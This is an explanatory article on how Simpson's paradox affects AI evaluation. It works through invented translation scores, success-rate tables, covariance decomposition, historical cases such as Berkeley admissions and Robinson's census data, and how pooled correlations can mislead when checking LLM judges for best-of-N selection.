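# Simpson's paradox in AI evaluation: how pooling scores across test items can hide or reverse a trade-off between two qualities

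## How pooled scores and single items can disagree

Simpson's paradox occurs when combining separate groups of data makes a relation between two quantities disappear or reverse. It matters in AI evaluation because evaluators nearly always combine a model's scores on hundreds or thousands of test questions into one published figure. Often they score more than one quality. A translation, for example, should keep the meaning of its source and also read well. A developer will then want to know whether improving one quality worsens the other, and pooled scores can suggest the wrong answer even when the scoring is accurate and the test is large.

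### Nine translations

In this example, which uses invented scores, a judge rates three machine translations of each of three source sentences, one easy, one medium and one hard. Each translation gets a score out of ten for adequacy, which is how well it preserves the meaning of the source, and another for fluency, which is how well it reads in the target language.

| Sentence | Translation 1 | Translation 2 | Translation 3 | Mean |
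|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | (8, 10) | (9, 9) | (10, 8) | (9, 9) |
| Middling | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | (7, 5) | (6, 6) |
| Hard | (2, 4) | (3, 3) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) |

Each sentence is an *item*, the general word for one test question, prompt or source sentence. Each translation is an *output*, one answer to one item. A *system* is whatever produces the outputs, either a model or a model with fixed settings.

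Within each row, each extra point of adequacy comes with one point less of fluency. A correlation measures how closely two scores move together, from +1 (always in the same direction, in exact proportion) through 0 to −1 (always in opposite directions, in exact proportion). The *within-item correlation*, which compares different outputs for the same item, is −1 in all three rows. The *pooled correlation*, which compares all nine outputs regardless of which sentence they translate, is +0.8, because scores differ far more between sentences than between translations of the same sentence. A change of sign between the groups and the combined data is called a *reversal*.

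The positive figure comes from differences in difficulty. Harder sentences get lower marks on both qualities, so difficulty is a *common cause* of the two scores. The *between-item correlation* isolates this effect by comparing only the items' mean scores, (9, 9), (6, 6) and (3, 3). Here it is +1.

A fourth correlation, the *correlation of system averages*, depends on which system produced which translations. If each of three systems wrote all the translations in one column, their average marks would be (5, 7), (6, 6) and (7, 5), and the correlation would be −1. If each system instead wrote three translations, one from each row and each column, all three systems would average (6, 6) and the correlation would be undefined. If one system translated all the easy sentences, another all the middling ones and the third all the hard ones, the correlation would be +1.

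All of these numbers are correct. The pooled correlation is useful for predicting the fluency of a randomly drawn translation from its adequacy. If the adequacy is 10, the fluency is probably high. But the correlation is a bad guide for a translator revising a single sentence. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in real translations.

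The same structure can occur outside language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example with coffee and intelligence tests, adapted from work by Rogier Kievit and colleagues. Suppose coffee makes people slightly nervous, so each person does a little worse on days when they drink more of it, but better-educated people drink more coffee and score higher. A researcher who tests everyone repeatedly and pools the results will find that drinking more coffee is associated with much better scores, even though coffee lowers each person's score. Each person in this example corresponds to a test item, and education corresponds to difficulty.

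### The older form: success rates

Most textbook accounts of the paradox use success rates instead of correlations. Two invented systems, A and B, have each attempted 100 tasks.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |
| System B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

A has a higher success rate than B on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall rate is 21 points lower. The overall rate is an average of the two group rates, weighted by the shares of easy and hard tasks that each system faced. A's overall rate is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50 = 59, and B's is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80. A scores lower overall because 80% of its tasks were hard, compared with 20% of B's.

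A reversal requires two conditions. First, the ranges of the group rates must overlap. Here A's worst rate (50%) is below B's best (90%); otherwise, no choice of weights could put B ahead. Second, the systems must have different mixes of easy and hard tasks. If both had the same share *w* of easy tasks, A would lead by 5*w* + 10(1 − *w*) points, which is always between 5 and 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general theorem that a reversal cannot occur if the grouping variable has no association with the thing under comparison.

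So simple averages over a shared test set, where every system attempts every item, cannot produce the rates form. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) calculates, for any two systems on a leaderboard, the smallest shift of weight between groups of tasks that would erase the leader's advantage. If the leader is ahead in every group, that distance is infinite. If each system leads in some group, a different mix of tasks can change the order, but that is ordinary disagreement between groups, not a paradox. This disagreement also seems to matter less than noise. Among the 45 pairs of top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified (a benchmark of real software bugs), Huang found one whose comparison was sensitive to giving every code repository equal weight, and 39 that were too close to call.

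The restriction to simple averages matters, though. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, a study of how developers train language systems, separate metrics that are plain averages over items from metrics that are not. Accuracy, the share of items a system gets right, is a plain average, so it is safe from this reversal. Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserve the flag, so its denominator depends on how many cases the classifier flags. If "attempted" in the table above is replaced with "flagged", the same counts could come from two classifiers that saw exactly the same data, and the one with better precision on both halves of the data would have worse precision overall. Yuan and colleagues find the same gap between per-item averages and whole-set scores in F1, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, and in BLEU, an automatic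 score for translations.

Systems that aren't scored on a shared test set normally handle different mixes of tasks. AI coding agents, for example, write software changes and submit them for human approval, and public records show which changes people accepted. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that people accepted 82% of documentation changes but 66% of bug fixes. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's submissions, a larger share than for any other agent. Devin's overall acceptance rate was much lower than OpenAI Codex's, but its rate on test-writing tasks was higher, at 64.7% against 59.6%.

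The correlation form does not need this imbalance. In the nine-translation table, the pooled correlation is +0.8 even if every system translates every sentence. The rates form depends only on a link between system and difficulty, which a shared test set removes. In the correlation form, pooled scores rise together because difficulty is linked to both adequacy and fluency. A shared test set leaves those links in place, so it does not solve this form of the problem.

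### From Yule to Berkeley

Karl Pearson described effects of this kind in 1899. In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903), Udny Yule showed that a medical treatment that does nothing for either sex can still seem to save lives if men and women die at different rates and receive it in different proportions. To avoid this, Yule proposed reporting the sexes separately or treating the same proportion of each.

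Edward Simpson's 1951 paper made the paradox famous with an example in which half of the treated patients recover, as do half of the untreated. Among men, however, about 61% of treated patients recover, compared with 57% of untreated patients. Among women, the rates are 44% and 40%. Colin Blyth named the effect after Simpson in 1972.

The best-known real case comes from the University of California, Berkeley, which in the autumn of 1973 admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. When *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a University of Pennsylvania teaching note drawn from a statistics textbook, weights the six largest departments the same way for both sexes, the adjusted rates are 39% for men and 43% for women. Unlike in the invented cases, the reversal does not hold in every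 group, since women had the higher rate in four of those six departments and the lower rate in two. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, use the case to warn people who audit algorithms for bias by comparing group averages.

Yuan and colleagues cite a calculation by Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman that about 2% of all possible tables with two treatments, two groups and two outcomes show a reversal. That figure assumes the tables are drawn at random. It is a poor guide to how often evaluators will meet the correlation form of the paradox, because some test items are reliably harder than others and difficulty tends to move several scores in the same direction.

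### Seeing a reversal and acting on one

Yuan and colleagues distinguish two puzzles that are usually both called Simpson's paradox. The first is why a reversal seems hard to believe, which the arithmetic explains. People are right that a method that helps in every group must help on average for any given mix of groups, but they overlook that the combined rates of two methods may come from different mixes. The second puzzle is how to use the data to make a decision, such as whether a buyer should choose A or B. The arithmetic does not settle that, because both sets of percentages are correct.

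For A and B, the separate results for easy and hard tasks seem the right ones to use, because a task's difficulty is set before either system attempts it and A is the better choice for both kinds. Alongside its medical example, Simpson's 1951 paper gave one about a pack of cards in which the combined figures were the sensible ones to use. The same could be true of the coding systems if "hard" meant that a task had taken more than an hour, and B's clumsy first attempts made tasks run long. B would then be partly responsible for the difficulty, and comparing the systems within each group would fail to count that against it.

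In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes, which a project's maintainers accept by merging) from five AI coding agents. Maintainers merged 53.8% of those that named a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of those that did not. But for four of the five agents, the merge rate was higher with a co-author. Copilot's rate was 47.4% with a co-author and 6.2% without, and Devin's was 55.1% with and 21.6% without. The gaps for Cursor and Claude Code were small enough to be due to chance. Codex's rate was slightly lower with a co-author, a difference that could also be due to chance. Codex dominated the pooled result because it supplied 64.9% of the pull requests, had most of them merged and hardly ever named a co-author.

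A software manager would be wrong to keep people out of the agents' work because of the pooled figures, or to insist on them because of the figures by agent. Splitting the data by agent reversed the sign of the gap, but splitting it further removed most of the gap that remained. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository, Devin's gap shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's stayed at 36.2, but more than half of its solo pull requests were unfinished drafts. Among its pull requests with several commits (separately saved changes), the gap fell to 4.8 points, which chance could explain. Only 38 of those were solo, so the data can't rule out a moderate benefit from involving people.

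### Why a negative correlation is not yet a trade-off

The same caution applies to the −1 in each row of the translation table. A *trade-off* means that, for a given item, getting more of one quality requires giving up some of the other. This is a claim about which outputs are possible, whereas a within-item correlation describes only the collected outputs. Lim and colleagues nevertheless treat a negative within-item correlation as the trade-off itself.

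If we add a fourth translation of the easy sentence, with marks of (10, 10), the correlation across the four is still negative, about −0.45. But a translator doesn't have to sacrifice either quality, because the new translation is best on both. Whether there is a trade-off depends on the *frontier*, the set of best attainable combinations, where one quality can rise only if the other falls. The frontier seemed to run from (8, 10) to (10, 8) in the original row, but the new translation replaces all of it with the single point (10, 10).

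A within-item correlation can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding a trade-off. If an item's four outputs score (4, 4), (6, 6), (8, 10) and (10, 8), the correlation is +0.8 because two of the outputs are poor on both qualities. Choosing between the two good outputs still means giving up some of one quality for more of the other. If nothing better is attainable, a system that already avoids the poor outputs faces this trade-off despite the positive correlation.

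A negative within-item correlation is still evidence of a trade-off. If two qualities compete, and the outputs for an item are all near the best attainable, the outputs that do well on one quality should tend to do worse on the other. Holding the item fixed also rules out its difficulty as an explanation. But three outputs per item are very few. If two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, about one item in seven will show a correlation below −0.9 by chance. How someone chose the outputs can matter just as much. In the invented table, each translation's marks add up to 18 for the easy sentence, 12 for the middling one and 6 for the hard one. Anyone who kept only translations with the same total would find a perfect negative correlation, whether or not adequacy and fluency compete.

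## The arithmetic of a reversal

The nine-translation table has a within-item correlation of −1 and a pooled correlation of +0.8. An exact formula connects the two and shows how much items have to differ before the pooled correlation changes sign.

### Splitting a covariance

The *variance* of a set of scores is the average squared difference from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The *covariance* of two scores is the average product of their differences from their respective means. It is positive if outputs that are above average on one quality tend to be above average on the other, and negative if they tend to be below average on the other. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation.

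The result depends on which mean the distances are measured from. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation*, explain this with an example in which a psychologist records people's coffee drinking and nervousness every day. A person's observation on one day can be below their own mean but above the overall mean across everyone. Its distance from the overall mean is the person's mean minus the overall mean, plus the observation minus the person's mean.

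An output's distance from the overall mean splits in the same way. The first translation of the easy sentence scored 8 for adequacy, which is 2 above the mean of all nine translations. That +2 is the sum of a between-item step of +3 (from the overall mean of 6 to the sentence's mean of 9) and a within-item step of −1 (from 9 to 8). The same translation scored 10 for fluency, which is 4 above the overall fluency mean, and that +4 is the sum of steps of +3 and +1.

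Multiplying the two distances, (3 − 1) × (3 + 1), produces four terms. One is the product of the between-item steps, another is the product of the within-item steps, and the other two mix the levels. Over all the outputs for an item, the mixed terms add up to zero. For the easy sentence, the between-item step for adequacy is always +3, while the within-item steps for fluency are +1, 0 and −1. Their products are +3, 0 and −3. The same cancellation happens in any data set, because distances from an item's own mean always add up to zero. This leaves:

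*covariance over all outputs = between-item covariance + within-item covariance*

A variance is the covariance of a score with itself, so it splits in the same way. For the nine translations, the parts are:

| | Between items | Within items | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of adequacy | 6 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Variance of fluency | 6 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Covariance | 6 | −0.67 | 5.33 |
| Correlation | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

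The first three rows add up from left to right, but the correlations do not. To combine them, an evaluator needs to know how much of each score's spread lies at each level. A quality's *between-item share* is the standard deviation of the items' means divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. Its *within-item share* is the standard deviation of outputs around their own items' means, divided by the same total. The squares of the two shares add up to 1. The formula is then:

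*pooled correlation = (product of the two between-item shares) × between-item correlation + (product of the two within-item shares) × within-item correlation*

In the table, the between-item share is √0.9 and the within-item share is √0.1 for both qualities. Multiplying the two qualities' shares gives weights of 0.9 between items and 0.1 within items, so the pooled correlation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

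The R function waba does this calculation (R Documentation, *Covariance Theorem Decomposition of Bivariate Two-Level Correlation*). It takes two sets of grouped scores and returns the four shares and the two correlations.

The within-item correlation in this formula comes from adding up the covariances and variances of all the items before dividing, so items whose outputs vary widely count for more than they would in a plain average of the items' correlations. Hamaker's *cross sectional correlation* gives an example with people in place of items. Half of them have a correlation of 0.8 between two measures and the other half have 0.2, which averages 0.5. But the people with the weaker correlation have four times the variance, so the correlation to use in the formula is 0.32.

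The average of the items' own correlations can even have the opposite sign from the formula's within-item correlation. Suppose that on half the items both qualities have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.8, and on the other half they have a variance of 9 and a correlation of +0.2. The average correlation is −0.3. The average covariance is (−0.8 + 1.8) ÷ 2 = 0.5 and the average variance is 5, so the formula's within-item correlation is 0.5 ÷ 5 = +0.1. Someone who wants to know whether a typical item shows a negative relation should therefore look at the items' own correlations, and use the formula's figure only to explain the pooled result.

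### Robinson's regions

The usual source for this formula is Robinson (1950), *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, a paper about the United States census. Sociologists who wanted to know how individuals behaved often had only percentages for districts or states, so they correlated those instead. Robinson objected to this common practice and called the results *ecological correlations*. The between-item correlation is one, with items in place of districts, and the correlation of system averages is another.

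Robinson wrote the formula with the ecological correlation on the left-hand side and called it one of the basic equations of the analysis of covariance. He left out the derivation for lack of space. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the warning back further, to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1939.

In the 1930 census, people born abroad were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the United States, with a correlation of +0.118 across individuals. But when Robinson compared the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate people in the nine census divisions, the correlation was −0.619. Divisions with many immigrants had less illiteracy, so their native-born residents must have been unusually literate.

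In the census, differences within divisions determined the sign of the correlation for individuals, whereas in the translation table, differences between sentences outweighed those within them. A person's division was a poor predictor of whether that person could read. About 4% of people were illiterate overall and no division's rate was above 10%, so differences between divisions could account for at most about 6% of the variance in illiteracy. The strong negative correlation across divisions therefore had too little weight to cancel the positive relation within them.

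Robinson also found that the ecological correlation depended on how the census drew its boundaries. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was −0.526 across the 48 states, weaker than across the nine divisions. The correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions, but only 0.203 for individuals. Merging small areas into larger ones reduces the between-area shares. The ecological correlation equals the pooled correlation minus the within-area part, all divided by the product of those shares, so it usually gets stronger. The same probably happens when an evaluator correlates the average scores of whole topics or benchmarks instead of scores on single questions.

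Robinson described the within-area figure as an average of the areas' own correlations, weighted by population. Hamaker's example shows that this is not true in general, although it is exact if the scores are equally spread out in every area. Strictly, the ecological correlation also needs population weights, just as the between-item correlation should give more weight to items with more outputs. The weighting made almost no difference to Robinson's results. For race and illiteracy across the nine divisions, the correlation was 0.946 with weights and 0.944 without.

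### When the sign flips

Suppose the within-item correlation is negative and the between-item correlation is positive. The pooled correlation will be positive if the between-item covariance is larger than the within-item covariance, ignoring the minus sign. In terms of correlations, the condition is:

*(product of between-item shares) × between-item correlation > (product of within-item shares) × size of the within-item correlation*

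If both qualities have the same fraction of their variance between items, the pooled correlation is positive whenever that fraction is larger than *w* ÷ (*b* + *w*), where *b* is the between-item correlation and *w* is the size of the negative within-item correlation. For the nine translations, *b* and *w* are both 1, so the threshold is 0.5, and the actual fraction is 0.9. Weak trade-offs are easy to hide because a smaller *w* lowers the threshold, which is only 0.2 when the between-item correlation is 0.8 and the within-item correlation is −0.2.

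The fraction depends on which items the test contains. In the table, the three sentences have mean scores of 9, 6 and 3. If their means were 7, 6 and 5, and the differences among each sentence's translations stayed the same, the pooled correlation would be zero. With means of 6.5, 6 and 5.5, it would be −0.6. Two evaluators could study the same systems, find the same relation on every sentence and still report pooled correlations with opposite signs because one test had a wider range of difficulty.

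Large between-item shares occur in practice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in a language-model judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Both sets of scores measured the same quality, but if two competing qualities had these shares, the between-item and within-item weights would be about 0.77 and 0.22. Any between-item correlation above 0.29 would then hide even a perfect negative correlation within items.

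The formula also gives a minimum for the product of the between-item shares when the pooled correlation is known. If the within-item part is negative, the between-item part must be at least as large as the pooled correlation. No correlation is above 1, so the product of the between-item shares must be at least that large too. Lim and colleagues scored three collections of real translations using the probabilities a translation model gave them, and found pooled correlations of 0.625, 0.685 and 0.675, although the correlation within most sentences was negative. If the combined within-sentence correlation is also negative, the product of the between-sentence shares must be at least 0.625 in all three collections.

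Difficulty may not be the only reason for such large shares. Lim and colleagues note that their probability scores are sensitive to length, so a long sentence can score lower than a short one even when both are perfectly idiomatic. Anything that moves both scores together from item to item adds to the between-item covariance, even if it is unrelated to quality.

The two qualities will often have different shares. For example, correctness might depend mostly on the question, while politeness varies mostly from one answer to the next. The two weights in the formula then add up to less than 1, so the pooled correlation can be closer to zero than either of the correlations it combines. In one of Hamaker's examples, the correlation is 0.45 at both levels, but the between-person part is 20% of the variance for one measure and 80% for the other. Each weight is 0.4, and the pooled correlation is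 0.36. Unequal shares cannot create a reversal by themselves, but they make a pooled correlation near zero poor evidence that two qualities are unrelated.

### Pooling is not averaging

"Aggregate scores" can mean two calculations. Pooling plots every output on the same chart, so the nine translations remain nine points. Averaging replaces all of a system's outputs with a single point. Leaderboards normally use averaging, which can have the opposite effect on a trade-off from pooling.

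If each column of the table holds the translations of one of three systems, the correlation between the systems' average adequacy and average fluency is −1, compared with +0.8 for the pooled scores. Each system translated the same three sentences, so sentence difficulty shifts every system's average by the same amount. The averages therefore differ only because the systems differ, and every gain in adequacy from one system to another comes with an equal loss of fluency.

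The formula also works when outputs are grouped by system instead of by sentence. Differences between systems make up 0.1 of the variance in each score, and differences among a single system's outputs make up 0.9. The correlation between systems is −1. Within each system it is +1, because every system does better on both qualities when the sentence is easier. The pooled correlation is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, as before. The negative relation therefore appears within groups when outputs are grouped by sentence and between groups when they are grouped by system.

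Averaging does not by itself raise or lower correlations. Torres and Rouson (2024), in *Investigating the ecological fallacy through sampling distributions constructed from finite populations*, note that when normally distributed scores are sampled at random from an unlimited population, correlations between group averages have the same distribution as correlations between individual scores. An evaluator who sorted unrelated outputs into random groups and averaged each group would therefore see no systematic change in the correlation. Any such change must come from something the outputs in a group share. When the outputs in a group come from the same system, the obvious candidate is that system's general ability.

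### When some systems are better at everything

Skilled typists are usually both faster and more accurate than beginners, but anyone who speeds up tends to make more mistakes. Kurz uses typing data to show how comparisons between people can differ from comparisons within one person. Similarly, if AI systems differ in general skill, those with higher averages on one quality can also have higher averages on the other, even when the two qualities trade off on every item. This can happen even when all the systems take the same test, which removes the effect of difficulty.

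A small model makes this precise. Let A and B now stand for two qualities of an output, and suppose that the scores are:

*A = difficulty + ability + e*

*B = difficulty + ability − e*

Each item has a difficulty term, which is higher for easier items, and each system has an ability term. The last term, *e*, is different for every output and raises one quality by exactly as much as it lowers the other. In translation, it could represent the choice between a literal and a free rendering of a particular phrase. For a given item and system, A and B always have the same sum, so this is a real trade-off and not merely a negative correlation. The three terms are independent, with variances of 10 for difficulty, 1 for ability and 4 for *e*. Many systems each answer the same 100 items once.

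Difficulty is constant across different systems' outputs for one item. Ability contributes +1 to the covariance and *e* contributes −4, for a total of −3. The variance of each score is 1 + 4 = 5, so the within-item correlation is −3 ÷ 5 = −0.6. Some systems are better at both qualities, which keeps the correlation above −1 and partly hides the trade-off even here. If a single system answered one item many times, ability would be constant too and the correlation would be −1.

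Pooling all the outputs brings back the variation due to difficulty. The covariance is 10 + 1 − 4 = 7 and the variance is 10 + 1 + 4 = 15, so the pooled correlation is +0.47. This is also the average of the between-item and within-item correlations, weighted by their shares of the variance. Difficulty accounts for two thirds of the variance, with a correlation of +1, and the remaining third is within items, with a correlation of −0.6, which gives ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−0.6) = 0.47.

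The system averages have an even higher correlation. Difficulty cancels out because every system answered the same items. Ability remains because it affects all of a system's outputs equally. But *e* varies from item to item, so averaging over 100 items reduces its variance from 4 to 0.04. The covariance of the averages is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, their variance is 1.04, and the correlation is +0.92. On the leaderboard, the two qualities would appear to improve together almost perfectly, although every output involves a trade-off between them.

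With *n* items, the correlation of system averages in this model is (1 − 4/*n*) ÷ (1 + 4/*n*). It equals the within-item correlation of −0.6 at one item, reaches zero at four items and approaches +1 as *n* grows. A longer benchmark measures each system's average more precisely, but this makes the trade-off harder to see.

The correlation also depends on how much the systems differ in ability. If the ability variance were 0.04 instead of 1, as it might be among a few leading systems of similar quality, the correlation over 100 items would be zero. If the systems did not differ in ability, it would be −1 whatever the test's length, because the small remaining differences between averages would come entirely from *e*.

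Hamaker shows a similar effect in a simulation of 1,000 people with 1,000 observations each. On each measure, everyone has the same true mean, so stable differences between people cannot produce a correlation. Yet people's observed averages correlate at about 0.30, close to the within-person correlation of 0.32. *Observed Correlations between Person-means Depend on Within-person Correlations* (2024) uses simulations and a derivation to show that, in general, a correlation between observed averages mixes the true relation between people with the relation within each person. More observations reduce the within-person part only relative to real differences between people, so if there are no such differences, more data will not remove it.

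This calculation also depends on every system answering the same items. Suppose all systems have the same ability, but each answers a different random set of 100 items. The average difficulty then varies between systems with a variance of 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1, while the variance of the averaged *e* is still 0.04. The correlation of system averages is (0.1 − 0.04) ÷ (0.1 + 0.04) = +0.43. If every system had answered the same items, it would have been −1.

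### Trade-offs that belong to a system

In the model so far, no system has a lasting preference for A or B. Real systems may well have one. A developer might train a translation system to stay close to the source wording, for example, or tune a chatbot to give short answers. The model can represent this with a *style* term that is constant for each system, and raises A and lowers B by the same amount:

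*A = difficulty + ability + style + e*

*B = difficulty + ability − style − e*

Suppose style has a variance of 2 and is independent of the other terms. Averaging over 100 items still reduces *e* to almost nothing but leaves style unchanged, because a system's style affects its scores in the same way on every item. The covariance of the system averages is now 1 − 2 − 0.04 = −1.04, their variance is 1 + 2 + 0.04 = 3.04, and their correlation is about −0.34. The pooled correlation is still positive, at (10 + 1 − 2 − 4) ÷ 17 = +0.29. An evaluator who pools the scores would therefore see the two qualities rise together, even though the system averages show a trade-off.

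The correlation of system averages changes with the number of items in the test. With one item, it equals the within-item correlation.

| Items answered by every system | Without style | With style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.71 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 10 | +0.43 | −0.41 |
| 100 | +0.92 | −0.34 |
| 1,000 | +0.99 | −0.33 |

Averaging over many items therefore hides trade-offs that go one way on some items and the other way on others, but preserves those that are fixed traits of a system. Ability also affects the averages, so on a long test the correlation between the two qualities is negative only if style varies more than ability does. With a style variance of 0.5 instead of 2, the correlation over 100 items would be +0.30, even though every system had a fixed style that lowered one of the two qualities.

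## Choosing the level that fits the question

Correlations at different levels can differ and all be correct, so an evaluator must choose the level based on the decision to be made. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* attributes the paradox to inferences from one level to another, for example from populations to subgroups, or from differences between people to changes in one person over time. In AI evaluation, most decisions depend on one of four questions.

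| Question | What to hold fixed | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several outputs should someone use for one item? | The item | The outputs' scores on that item, and the within-item correlation |
| Which system should someone deploy on a given workload? | The mix of items | Each system's average scores on that mix |
| What does a change of setting cost one system? | The system and the items | The change in both scores on the same items |
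| Which items are hard? | The systems | The items' mean scores, and the between-item correlation |

Someone buying a system needs the averages more than the correlation between them. The three translation systems that averaged (5, 7), (6, 6) and (7, 5) had a correlation of −1, but if a fourth system averages (8, 8), the buyer should choose it. The averages should also be weighted to match the buyer's own work, so a law firm should give contracts more weight than a general test does.

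A change of setting is the easiest case because the levels can't conflict. The change in a system's average score is the average of the changes on the individual items. If a new setting raises adequacy and lowers fluency on every item, it must also raise average adequacy and lower average fluency.

A developer looking for hard items wants to measure difficulty rather than remove its effect. If items with low mean adequacy also have low mean fluency, the developer can find the hard items using only one of the two scores.

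Translation researchers face a similar choice between grouping scores by item, grouping them by system and pooling them all when they compare automatic scores with human ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) argues that a measure's meaning and intended use should determine whether it counts as system-level, even if it is calculated from scores on single sentences.

### Why the data cannot choose the level

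Two medical examples with identical numbers can require opposite choices. *Causal inference*, a review of a book on the subject, describes a drug trial in which patients who take the drug survive less often overall, although both men and women survive more often with it. Here the separate results are the right ones. If the two groups are instead patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, the combined result is the right one, because splitting patients by blood pressure removes part of the drug's effect.

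No statistical test could tell these cases apart, because the data are the same. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, makes the same point about related paradoxes and warns against using statistical criteria to guide causal analysis. To choose the right level, an evaluator needs to know what causes what.

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a rule for this, the *back-door criterion*. An analyst estimating the effect of one variable on another can hold a third fixed if it is not a result of the supposed cause and it blocks every path in the causal diagram that links the two through an arrow pointing into that cause. A common cause creates such a path. For instance, a difficult source sentence lowers both adequacy and fluency, which links the two scores even if rewording a translation would never move them in the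 same direction.

A translator changes the wording, and both scores change as a result, so neither score is strictly a treatment. The rule still applies because the wording cannot alter the source sentence. Holding the sentence fixed removes the effect of its difficulty without removing any effect of the wording. An evaluator who wants to know how a different output would change both scores should hold the item fixed whenever it is a common cause of them.

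Holding fixed something that both scores help to determine, such as a rater's overall grade, would be a mistake. This can create a negative correlation by itself, just as keeping only translations with the same total score can. Pearl compares this to tossing two coins. The tosses are independent, but if someone reveals that at least one came up tails, learning that the first was heads shows that the second was tails. Simpson's example with the pack of cards had this structure, so the combined figures were the sensible ones there.

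Holding one variable fixed may not be enough. In a study Pearl imagines, students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age whose parents have similar incomes. In the model with ability and difficulty terms, the within-item correlation was −0.6 across systems but −1 for a single system. The −0.6 is relevant to a user choosing among several systems' answers, while the −1 is relevant to a developer who wants to know what one system has to give up in one quality to improve the other.

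A weaker option is to hold one trait of the item fixed. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) compares fluency with an automatic adequacy score, COMET-KIWI, in translated paragraphs. Longer paragraphs got lower adequacy scores. After removing the effect of length from both measures, the researchers found a modest negative relation, which was stronger within most groups of paragraphs of similar length. For one of the two machine translation systems, however, the relation was not statistically significant. Paragraphs of the same length can still differ a lot in difficulty, so difficulty probably still affects both scores.

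In *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, Dong, Cai and Zhao reply to Pearl that common causes do not explain every case of the paradox, and they cite earlier arguments that some cases need no causal analysis at all. An evaluator seems not to need causal analysis to make predictions from the pooled correlation.

### What the wrong level costs: choosing the best of four answers

Developers often generate several answers to a prompt, ask another language model (a *judge*) to score them, and show the user the highest-scoring one. They commonly check a judge first by measuring how well its scores correlate with trusted reference scores across a large pooled set of answers. Landesberg tested whether a judge that does well on this check also picks good answers. The judge, GPT-5, scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. All the answers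 came from Llama models, and none was deliberately bad.

The pooled correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. Picking the answer the judge scored highest captured 21.0% of the gain that always picking the best answer would give over picking at random. The judge's top-scored answer was the best one for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick.

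This example has no trade-off, but the covariance formula still applies. Because 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts, the within-prompt correlation has a weight of only about 0.22 and contributes 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the pooled correlation. The remaining 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better answers overall, which doesn't help someone choose among four answers to one prompt.

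The judge could lose all ability to tell answers apart and still pass the usual check. If someone replaced each of its scores with its average score for that prompt, the formula would give a pooled correlation of about 0.48, slightly higher than before, even though every choice would then be a four-way tie.

Translation researchers have deliberately built a similar scorer. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 automatic scorers with expert ratings of English–German translations. One scorer uses only the source sentence. Its pooled correlation with the expert ratings was 0.262, well above the 0.149 for BLEU. Its within-sentence correlation was zero, because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score.

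Pooling can also make a scorer look worse than it is, so an evaluator can't assume that a pooled figure is always too generous. DiIanni and Deutsch propose correlating the differences between translations of the same sentence, which is mathematically the same as the within-item correlation in the covariance formula. The automatic score CometKiwi had a pooled correlation of 0.229, which rose to 0.288 by this measure.

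Landesberg's result is a weakening rather than a reversal, because the correlation is positive at both levels, but the practical damage was still considerable.

Some of that damage came from the scoring format. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to both answers in about two thirds of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, the captured gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on the same 7,000 pairs. But in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

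Improving the pooled correlation is no substitute for measuring at the level that fits the question. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely, without reversing the order of any two answers. Pooled correlations rose by about 23% on average, but the captured gain fell by 0.3 percentage points.

The same five judges, tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts, also give some support to the pooled correlation.

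| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

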